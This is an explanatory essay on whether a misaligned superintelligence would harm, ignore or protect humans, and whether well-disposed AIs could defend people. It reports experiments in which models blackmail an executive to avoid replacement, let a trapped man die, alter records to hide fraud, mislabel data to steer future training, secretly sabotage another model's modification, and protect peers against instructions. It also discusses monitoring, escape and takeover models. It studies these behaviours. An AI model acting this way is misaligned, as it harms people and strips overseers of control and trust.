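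Christiano thought training would produce much less spite in AIs than evolution produced in humans, because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it. The other participant suggested that AIs might learn spite by competing with each other in training, since other AIs might cheat an AI less often if it always took revenge. This participant also suggested that developers might cause spite by accident while trying to teach a sense of justice.

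An AI could deliberately hurt people without disliking them. It could threaten to harm humans in order to get something from anyone who cared about them, then carry out the threat to show it was serious. Greenblatt also considers an AI that carries out such threats because somebody else pays it to.

He thinks these possibilities are unlikely even when taken together, so he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at only 4%. He doubts the ones that come from training mainly because he thinks an AI that reflected carefully on what it wanted would probably settle on something more general than the condition of the particular humans alive at the time.

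Unlikely outcomes can still matter if they are bad enough. A cruel AI, or one that needs hostages, has a reason to keep people alive in misery, and an indifferent AI does not. Greenblatt thinks that carrying out threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. The participant who asked about cruelty said they might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than act on all its feelings about humanity. This may be a reason to work on the character of AIs that humans fail to control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests such work, in the hope that people could at least keep these AIs from having "actively terrible values".

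### Would a weak preference survive reflection?

Greenblatt's reason for expecting malice to fade could apply to kindness too. An AI that reconsidered its preferences might decide that living humans weren't special, whether it had started out liking or disliking them. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect any slight care to disappear once an AI begins to reflect on itself and change how it works. But the care could instead become more general, and an AI that respected the wishes of all weaker beings would still respect ours. General malice seems less likely to last than general care, because it would bring the AI into conflict with every other powerful system.

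Power might also change an AI's preferences. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues that human niceness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that a very different mind would differ in those details. We have learned to watch for the ways power corrupts people, but it might corrupt an AI in other ways that nobody has thought to guard against.

Soares and Christiano disagreed most clearly about how a mind that could do almost anything would treat humans if it cared about them slightly. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them become creatures that understood friendship. The fish might regard that as no better than being killed. Christiano replied that ordinary people ask others what they want, and try something else if the others hate the proposed help.

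Soares was more worried about help that people would accept. They might agree to every step and still reach an outcome that would have horrified them at the start. He compared them to teenagers who suddenly have the power to commit forever to their foolish philosophies.

Christiano seems more convincing on survival, because an AI needs very little wisdom to understand that people don't want to die. Soares's point is much stronger against the idea that the survivors would have a good future. Christiano's view still requires the AI to care what people say, and that may depend on how it became misaligned. A commenter in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* thought that an AI was more likely to keep some concern for human welfare if it went wrong because companies cut corners under economic pressure. If training had instead given it a goal unrelated to anything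 its developers intended, it might have no such concern.

By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans around and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them. Whether that counts as survival depends on how much the AI changes them. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent.

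## What do tests of current models show about hostility and care?

Whether training produces care, malice or neither is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested today's models for signs of all three. These tests are all limited because every model in them still depends on people, who can retrain or delete it.

### Do models harm people only when threatened?

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. The study put each of 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that a new executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

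A later replication on smaller models varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals independently, with 100 runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs that ended in blackmail.

| What the model faced | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a goal conflict | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Replacement only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
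| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models never resorted to blackmail in 300 runs with neither pressure, so their true rate in this scenario is probably below about 1%. This fits instrumental conflict much better than active hostility, because a model that wanted to hurt people for its own sake would have had the same opportunity in every condition. When Gemma faced only a goal conflict, it mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 90% of runs but never used it.

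More capable models may do harm with less provocation. DeepSeek Chat used blackmail in 24% of runs when it faced replacement but no conflict over goals, compared with 72% when it faced both replacement and a goal conflict. In a harsher scenario, an executive is stuck in an overheating server room and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. DeepSeek V3.2 let him die in all 100 runs. Some newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did harm in at most 1% of runs in any of these scenarios, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the scenarios were tests.

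*SurvAIval* (2026) covers more ordinary situations, such as an agent having to report its own mistakes or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, agents put their own preservation ahead of what their user needed in 26.4% of episodes. The rate varied from 4% to 64% between models and also depended heavily on the pressures in the scenario.

Models also harm people who don't threaten them, if a user asks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated founder who is closing his start-up and has quietly paid himself $35,000. He asks an AI agent to help with the paperwork, including records that show the payment. Two of the 13 models never altered company records to hide evidence against him, but one did so in all 20 of its runs. The start-up's investors posed no threat to the models, so this looks closer to indifference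 than to instrumental conflict, though some models may have missed the fraud.

The blackmail results are mildly encouraging because they suggest that a superintelligence that people could no longer switch off would lack one common reason for harming us. But in the condition with neither pressure, the model also had nothing to gain from blackmail. None of these scenarios includes harmless people who own land or energy that the model could use, and an indifferent superintelligence would be most dangerous in that situation.

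### Were the models playing a part?

Anthropic's researchers now think the blackmail scenario's resemblance to the start of a thriller explains much of Claude 4's behavior in it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out that the model's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance for acting as an agent with access to email. They think it therefore treated the prompt as a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

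In one test, an AI could sabotage cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A different name doesn't make the situation any more threatening, so a simple wish to survive can't explain the difference.

Training a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training another model on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

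Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that the same behaviour can have several causes. A model might be following unclear instructions, playing a role, finishing its task out of habit, or pursuing a goal of its own. In one well-known test, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and later work traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

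Researchers can look for a motive by keeping the story the same and changing only the consequences of the model's action. Lynch and colleagues did this by asking models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When told instead that the label "compliant" would be used this way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%.

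Opus 4.8 therefore seems to have chosen its labels partly for their effect on future models, which is roughly what it means to have a goal. But the researchers had selected refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to approve of, and the share of wrong labels fell to 16.7% when they added an option to decline.

So current models show signs of both roles and motives. The difference matters little to the man in the server room, but it matters for predicting how a model will behave in other situations. A model may drop a role when the prompt resembles a different story, but it should keep a goal. If the blackmail was mostly role-play, we learn more from it about the stories in the training data than about what a superintelligence would do once people no longer wrote its prompts.

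### Can narrow training make a model hostile?

The clearest expressions of hostility come from models that researchers have trained on bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then called for the eradication of humans and told users to electrocute themselves when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

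Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI. They found that bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car repair had a stronger effect than flawed code. They also found a pattern of activity inside the models they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the affected models made them behave better. Some models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

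The character seems to come from human writing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to similar patterns in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while still describing themselves as aligned, so asking a model whether it is hostile may not reveal much.

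Most studies give each model a single score for misalignment, which doesn't show whether it has become hostile to people or merely dishonest. Domingues and colleagues measured anti-human sentiment separately, after fine-tuning eight models on 13 sets of bad examples. If r is the share of hostile answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The score is 0 if the share of hostile answers doesn't change and 1 if every answer becomes hostile. A rise from 10% to 40%, for example, gives 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33.

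| Model | Rise in anti-human sentiment | Average rise across eight kinds of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. Newer models may be harder to corrupt, but it may also be that the fine-tuning method didn't reach much of Qwen3.8's unusual network. Fine-tuning on flawed code also had less effect than in the original experiment. Models trained this way had an average misalignment score of 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually ask.

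These scores depend heavily on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, and about 6% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A low rate may therefore show only that unusual training has disrupted the model.

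Emergent misalignment comes closer to active hostility than blackmail does, because no one has threatened the model. Hostility of this kind wouldn't fade as humans became weaker. But the models only answered questions, and giving hostile answers didn't set back any other goal they might have. An actively hostile system would harm people even when doing so set back its other goals, and these tests don't measure that.

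The hostile character is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by flawed code. That is reassuring while developers can spot the problem and retrain the model, but it would be much less reassuring if they lost control of it.

### How do models weigh people against AIs?

A model can give human lives some weight and still rank them below other things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models were surprisingly consistent, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

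The researchers used such choices to work out how many units of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

These exchange rates can make a modest preference look extreme. The researchers fitted the value of N units of a good with the curve

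U(N) = a ln N + b,

so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 1 to 10. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. Suppose d is 0.5. The exchange rate is about 12 to 1 if a is 0.2, but less than 3 to 1 if a is 0.5. A model that pays little attention to numbers will therefore seem willing to sacrifice many lives for one.

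It is also unclear whether models act on these rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly consistent preferences in seven newer models. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know what was at stake chose the text written for the model's preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, barely above chance. When the researchers told the models to try hard, their text won 76.8% of the time.

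That experiment used outcomes involving religions, nationalities, animals and policies, so it doesn't directly test GPT-4o's apparent preference for AIs. Preferences may also depend on the job a model is doing, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues. GPT-4o's ranking isn't evidence of hostility, and it is slight evidence against complete indifference because it gave human lives some weight. But if a superintelligence acted on a ranking like this, people could lose out whenever their interests conflicted with those of AIs.

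Models also tend to prefer text written by AIs. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, tested this with descriptions of products and academic papers. The models mostly favoured versions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over versions by people. The researchers call this a possible form of discrimination against humans in general. A later re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing, which makes the bias look more like a shared taste in prose than loyalty. People could still lose sales or jobs if AIs made most purchasing and hiring decisions, even without any AI wishing them harm.

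### Do models protect one another?

The evidence is stronger that models sometimes side with other AIs against people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted against its instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human patterns, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be showing "AI solidarity".

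Lynch and colleagues found something similar in a simulated AI company. The company planned a change to a model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro believed the change would leave that model unable to withdraw its consent. Gemini interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most other models interfered in some runs too, but they almost always told the team. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario partly to provoke Gemini, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

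Models are less protective in everyday situations. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models would comfort or help other AIs. In one setting, the model managed another AI that had received abusive comments on its code. Claude, Gemini and GPT models comforted it in 43% of cases on average, but no model reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10% of its runs. When the other AI was only a struggling peer, the same three supported it in 14% of cases.

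The researchers warn that models may do these things without caring about other AIs. They cite a recent incident in which AI agents cooperated in an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers. But the agents may also have treated the group as a single self.

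A model that disobeys people to protect another AI is, from their point of view, in instrumental conflict with them. The implications for human survival depend on why the model does it. A general aversion to harm would cover people as well as AIs, and it might persist after the AI no longer needed people. Solidarity among AIs could also persist, but it wouldn't extend to people.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini treated models from their own families better than other models, which a general aversion to harm wouldn't predict. Grok treated other Grok models worse, which is hard to reconcile with solidarity.

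### Is there evidence of care for people?

Current models show some concern for others, at least when it requires little sacrifice. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) gave 24 models a series of choices between two options. On average, they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They rated their own altruism higher, at an average equivalent to 77.5% on the same scale.

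A model's generosity also depends on the role its prompt assigns. In a game described in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model decides how to split a sum of money with another player, who has no say. The model gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt assigned it a generous persona and 22.1% when it assigned a selfish one. People in similar experiments give about 28%.

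Concern about harm can also affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman told models that winning the writing competition would fund something harmful. Their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written for a competition without that consequence. The models' own rankings had made no clear difference, so the lower win rate may reflect an aversion that developers trained into them. The result is still evidence that care can influence what models do as well as what they say.

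GPT-5.5 in the fraud scenario may be the closest thing to a well-disposed system in these experiments. It altered the founder's records in 13 of 20 runs, but in at least one run it disobeyed his order to stop and warned the investors, who had no way to make it help them. Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure, because the model took an irreversible step using private information and could have been wrong about the fraud. They would have preferred it to refuse any further work. An AI that protects people against its user's wishes may be useful in a conflict between AIs, but today's developers have good reasons to discourage that behavior.

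No experiment can yet show how a model would behave if it didn't depend on people, but telling a model that nobody is watching is a partial substitute. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points higher when it was told that no human would see its actions than when it was told that a compliance team would review them. The rates for the newer Claude and GPT models stayed at 0–1% in both cases. That is encouraging, but a model that suspects a test may not believe it is unobserved, and even an unobserved model has reason to expect that its developer could find out later and retrain it.

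## Could well-disposed systems protect humans by holding more compute?

The tests on current models suggest that future AI systems could include some that protect people and others that would harm them if that served the systems' goals. People might then survive some hostile superintelligences if the protective ones were strong enough to stop them.

### Why relative power matters

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). He compares a hostile superintelligence to North Korea, which probably has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Those weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state ranked 178th in GDP per person.

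Barak concludes that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He accepts that we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. If there were many, the outcome would depend on the balance of power between them.

Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to compute, which people and AIs can use for attack, defence, or neutral purposes such as making money. The world is fairly orderly today because police forces, armies and other protective institutions have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Superintelligence would make both sides more effective, and he thinks order could survive as long as defence kept its lead.

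The defending systems wouldn't have to care about people. Barak would rather have AIs obey detailed rules written by humans, and use their own moral judgement only where the rules are unclear. But then whoever controls most of the compute has to want it used for defence. Barak hopes this will be institutions that answer at least partly to the public.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler version of the argument in a 2024 interview with TIME. He said that if someone built a badly behaved AI, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own powerful weapons. He wants companies to publish their models because he thinks this speeds up progress and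 keeps the good side ahead.

LeCun's good AIs have to be smarter than the bad ones, and it isn't clear that outnumbering them would be enough. A thousand chess beginners would probably still lose to a grandmaster. Barak's approach avoids this problem only if a side can use extra compute to make its AIs think better, not just to run more copies of them.

North Korea is good evidence that humanity can survive a weak but dangerous enemy, but much poorer evidence that the stronger side can prevent millions of deaths. The rest of the world has thousands of times North Korea's income but hasn't managed to take away its nuclear weapons, and couldn't be sure of stopping them all if it fired them. They probably remain unused mainly because Kim Jong Un would expect to lose everything in the war that followed. An AI with hidden copies of itself might have less to fear from retaliation.

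### How big a lead do the defenders need?

Suppose the attackers have a share A of the compute used in a conflict and the defenders have a share D. Let k be the offence-defence ratio, meaning the number of units of defensive effort needed to stop one unit of attack. The defenders hold if

D > kA.

If everyone is on one side or the other, A = 1 − D, so the defenders need

D > k / (k + 1).

| Offence-defence ratio (k) | Share of compute the defenders need |
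|---|---|
| 0.25 | More than 20% |
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 1.5 | More than 60% |
| 9 | More than 90% |
| 20 | More than 95.2% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

In the earlier example, 5 well-disposed systems out of 100 hold 60% of the compute, so they can protect people only if k is below 1.5. If they held 90%, k would only have to be below 9. If they held 5%, k would have to be below about 0.05, so defence would have to be 19 times easier than attack.

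The argument therefore works if the well-disposed systems are few but hold most of the power. If they hold less power than their opponents, they can win only if defence is easier than attack, which Barak doesn't claim. He says only that the ratio is finite, and he has in mind defenders who completely dominate, with a lead more like America's over North Korea than its lead over Russia.

The formula counts only the compute that each side uses in the conflict. Suppose the well-disposed systems hold 60% of the world's compute but use a tenth of it for defence, while hostile systems use all of the other 40% for a surprise attack. The attackers start with an advantage of nearly 7 to 1, and the defenders have to survive until they can move the rest of their compute to defence. Barak wants AI companies to use a fixed and fairly high share of compute for safety research and monitoring at all times,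 which would reduce this problem.

The value of k also depends on the kind of attack, which the attackers can choose. Suppose k is 2 for attacks on computers, 3 for attacks on power and food supplies, and 5 for attacks with diseases, and the attackers have 10% of the compute. If the defenders can wait to see which attack is coming and then use all their compute against it, they need 5 × 10% = 50%. If they have to prepare fully for all three at once, they need 20% + 30% + 50% = 100%, but they have only 90%. Compute can switch tasks in seconds, but vaccines and spare electrical transformers have to be stockpiled before an attack.

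A defence that falls short of the threshold wouldn't necessarily mean extinction. Barak expects the damage to rise with the attackers' effort, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they try to kill the last survivors. He thinks it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. Even so, billions of people could die in the stage where damage rises quickly.

### Could the defenders copy the attackers?

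Paul Christiano has proposed, as a rough rule, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could mark any square, pretend to be going second, and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the strategy can't exist. The real world has many players who all move at once, so no proof like this applies to it directly, and Christiano offers the assumption as an approximation.

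Suppose humans and their aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide themselves into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group were as capable as the unaligned AI and copied its strategy, all 100 parties should end up with about equal influence on average, so the humans would keep about 99% of the total. They could do even better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

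The same reasoning is much less helpful to a small group. A majority can always split up and act like many minorities, but an AI with 1% of the world's resources can't buy up most of the chip factories or inspect every data centre. If the well-disposed systems were the ones with 1%, the others could use strategies that work only on a large scale, and the well-disposed systems couldn't copy them.

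There are also several ways in which the assumption could fail for a majority:

- **Humans are fragile.** An AI could start wars, pandemics or famines, or threaten to. People couldn't respond in kind against something that doesn't eat or breathe.
- **The majority may not act together.** The 99 groups would have their own quarrels, while a single AI would not.
- **People don't always know what they want.** An AI that faithfully obeys its users will also carry out their mistakes, and some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.
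- **People want to live well now.** If the humans' resources grew by 50% a year because they spent part of their income, and the AI's grew by 100% because it reinvested everything, the AI would go from 1% to half of the total in about 16 years.
- **Aligned AIs may be less able.** If developers make them safe by making them more cautious, 99 groups with 1% each are no longer a match for 99 copies of the unaligned AI.

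Christiano discusses about ten such problems and sees them mostly as things to fix. Some of his readers think these problems make the assumption so unrealistic that there is little point in building on it.

Human fragility seems the most serious problem for survival, because the assumption is only about influence. Well-disposed AIs could eventually win a war and hold 99% of the world's computers after every human had died.

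### Could many AIs restrain the strongest one?

Instead of one large defender, people might rely on a crowd of AIs that watched each other. McKay Jensen tests this idea with a simple model in *“Redundant” AI alignment*. There are n AIs, and each has a level of capability drawn at random from the same distribution. Each also has some chance of going out of control. If one does, the best M of the others try to stop it, and they succeed if

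a × M^(−c) × (their total capability) > the rebel's capability.

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how much they lose by having to work together. The number a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escaped AI.

Suppose 100 AIs each have a capability of 1. If they cooperate perfectly (c = 0), their combined capability is 100. If c is 0.5, it falls to 100 / √100 = 10, and if c is 1, it is 1, the same as a single AI working alone. Jensen thinks escaping is probably easier than stopping an escape, and his central guess for a is about 0.37. With c at 0.5, the 100 AIs could then stop a rebel with a capability of up to 0.37 × 10 = 3.7, but not one with a capability of 4.

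If the AIs can't cooperate at all and a is 1, only the strongest one can escape, so the chance of disaster is the chance that this AI goes out of control. Adding more AIs doesn't reduce that chance, and could increase it if more capable AIs are more likely to rebel, because the strongest of 200 is usually stronger than the strongest of 10.

Jensen then runs the model with a range of values for a and c, assuming an average 5% chance that any given AI rebels. In an early period, when the AIs are still fairly similar, there is a 95% chance that the risk of disaster is 15% or less with 10 AIs, and about 1% or less with 200. In a later period, a risk above 10% is quite likely even with 200 AIs.

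The later period is more dangerous because each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so small differences between AIs become very large. In Jensen's early distribution, the best of 200 AIs is typically about 16 times as capable as the middle one. In the later distribution, the best is about 6,000 times as capable as the middle one and may be stronger than all the others combined. Jensen would recommend using many AIs in this way while superhuman AI is new, but expects the protection to weaken, perhaps quickly.

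The same growing gaps could help people if the strongest AI happened to be well-disposed. That one system could then restrain all the others, making it the smallest possible protective minority. But people would depend completely on its goals, and on nobody having made a mistake about those goals.

The results for 200 AIs are probably too optimistic. At a 5% rate, about 10 of them would rebel at some point, but the model counts the other nine as guards when calculating whether one rebel can be stopped. Jensen mentions that rebels might hide their intentions and help each other instead. The model also assumes that AIs go wrong independently, which is doubtful if they are copies of one another or were trained similarly.

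### What if some weapons can't be stopped?

Defenders with a large lead might still lose to a single weapon. One commenter on Barak's post expects superintelligence to produce about 100 years of technological progress in 5 years, including many very lethal technologies. The well-disposed AIs would have to find a defence against each one in time.

Suppose there are 10 such technologies and the defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one. Their chance of stopping all 10 is

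0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

If well-disposed systems have a 99% chance of stopping each of 10 independent threats, they have about a 90% chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 99%, they would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

Barak replied that this argument seemed to treat the offence-defence ratio as infinite, and he didn't see why it would be. The commenter agreed that it was probably finite for most technologies, but said that a finite requirement can still be too high for defenders to meet. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, nobody could have stopped it, although stopping an asteroid is possible in principle. A few disasters may also be impossible to stop once they have begun. The commenter's example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a different state and destroys everything it reaches. The only defence would be to prevent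 anyone from starting it, perhaps through mass surveillance.

This worry is closely related to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in a 2019 paper. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless people become much better at preventing it, partly because governments have a limited ability to stop individuals from doing dangerous things.

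Barak rejects the hypothesis. He thinks if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies before unaligned ones do, which gives everyone time to prepare. His example is a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers. He also thinks Bostrom's view of governments looks out of date, because during the COVID-19 pandemic governments quickly imposed restrictions that would have seemed unthinkable a year earlier.

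Finding a weapon first helps only if the defence doesn't take much longer to build than the weapon. By March 2026, Barak himself sounded less confident about governments. He wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that society was not ready for AI, including its growing abilities in biology and hacking, and showed no sign of getting ready.

A better reply to the calculation is that the defenders may not need a separate answer to every weapon. If they find the hostile AIs and shut them down, they stop all 10 technologies at once. Barak argues more generally that detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than blocking it. An attacker who meets a refusal can try again and needs to succeed only once, but an attacker who is under observation has to escape notice every time. If a plot takes 100 steps and each has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance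 that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

This could greatly favour the defenders, as long as a clever attacker can't learn which steps raise alarms and avoid them. Barak was encouraged that models had so far shown little sign of serious scheming or collusion, which meant developers could use some models to monitor others. He warned that if this changed, even measuring whether models were aligned would be hard.

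Watching everyone closely enough to catch such plots could also be oppressive. Barak recognises the conflict with privacy and worries that governments could use AI to control their populations. People might survive under such a system without having anything like a good future.

### How hard is it to defend against a plague?

Biology may be where attackers have the biggest advantage. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, responds to the argument that good AIs would beat bad ones. He points out that a small group of rogue AIs could choose a form of attack that strongly favours the attacker, such as developing a biological weapon in secret and releasing it all at once.

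Human armies rarely use biological weapons, mainly because the disease might spread back to their own side. An AI that wanted to get rid of humanity wouldn't have this worry. Bengio also doubts that an AI will behave well just because its owner does, so a majority of good people may not give us a majority of good AIs.

Extra compute may not help much once a disease is spreading. If cases kept doubling every three days, one case would become more than 8 billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow as people recover, die or avoid each other, but a vaccine that took six months to manufacture could arrive too late even if an AI designed it in an afternoon. Defenders would need masks, air filters and disease monitoring in place before the attack.

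Ryan Greenblatt and Barak tried to put numbers on the balance in the comments under Barak's post, where they discussed mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life, and immune systems might not recognise them. Greenblatt guessed that 50 experts trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle create them with perhaps 10 years and plenty of money. He thought the bacteria would most likely kill most people if nobody stopped the experts.

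Barak replied that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers, a lead of 100 to 1. Greenblatt thought that even this lead might not keep deaths below 30%, so k could be well over 100, and the defenders would need more than 99% of the relevant expertise. Doctors might keep many people alive with new antibiotics, but most large plants could die, leaving people with very little to eat. Another commenter thought mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and people could eventually counter them. Barak admitted that he wasn't a biologist and wasn't sure that intelligence was the main thing either side lacked.

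They also disagreed about how much harder an attack gets as it approaches total destruction. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would take at least ten times as much effort as killing 90%, while Greenblatt guessed about twice as much. Greenblatt added that an attacker doesn't have to destroy everything in one attack. An AI that began with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's would then have about twice as much as all its rivals combined. A plague would reduce rivals' resources less directly, because it kills people but leaves computers intact, so the well-disposed AIs could keep fighting if they could run the power stations without human help.

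Despite all this, Greenblatt thinks that people and their AIs could win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He also guesses that defence isn't at much of a disadvantage once both sides have reached the limits of technology. But he notes that the necessary defences might include moving everyone into sealed laboratories or turning them into software. His pessimism about biology mostly concerns the earlier period, when people can make the weapons but haven't built the defences.

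None of these figures comes from an experiment. LeCun cited an early 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the AI systems then available didn't make it easier to plan a biological attack, but he accepted that future systems would be "a different story". We can infer very little from that result about the models of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence.

### What has happened in cybersecurity so far?

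Computer security offers more real evidence, since AIs already work for both attackers and defenders. Three leading security experts said in March 2026 that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

Using compute to search for software flaws could, in principle, eventually favour defenders. Both sides can run the same tools on the same program, and once its makers fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against an updated copy. But somebody still has to install the update. If each of a company's 1,000 machines independently has a 99.9% chance of being up to date, there is about a 37% chance that all of them are, and an attacker may need just one outdated machine. Compute speeds up the search for flaws on both sides, but it does less for a hospital that can't switch off its machines to update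 them.

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) think attackers have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer there, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By December the agency was describing "a major step change" in AI's offensive ability.

Yet the damage has been smaller than these warnings might suggest. Martin also notes that software makers had issued fixes at record rates over the summer, while nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This fits Barak's view that the effort on both sides matters more than what an attacker could do in theory. But this is only a few months of evidence, and attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

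The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the closest thing so far to a fight between AIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, and the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

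The company had first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's safety rules hindered the investigation. The company said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Fortune (2026).

The episode offers some support to both sides. The defenders coped without the best models, so an attacker's advantage in capability isn't always decisive. But they caught the agents after the break-in. Catching an attack at that stage is good enough when the loss is some data and a few passwords that a company can change, but it would be no use if the attack killed people as soon as it succeeded.

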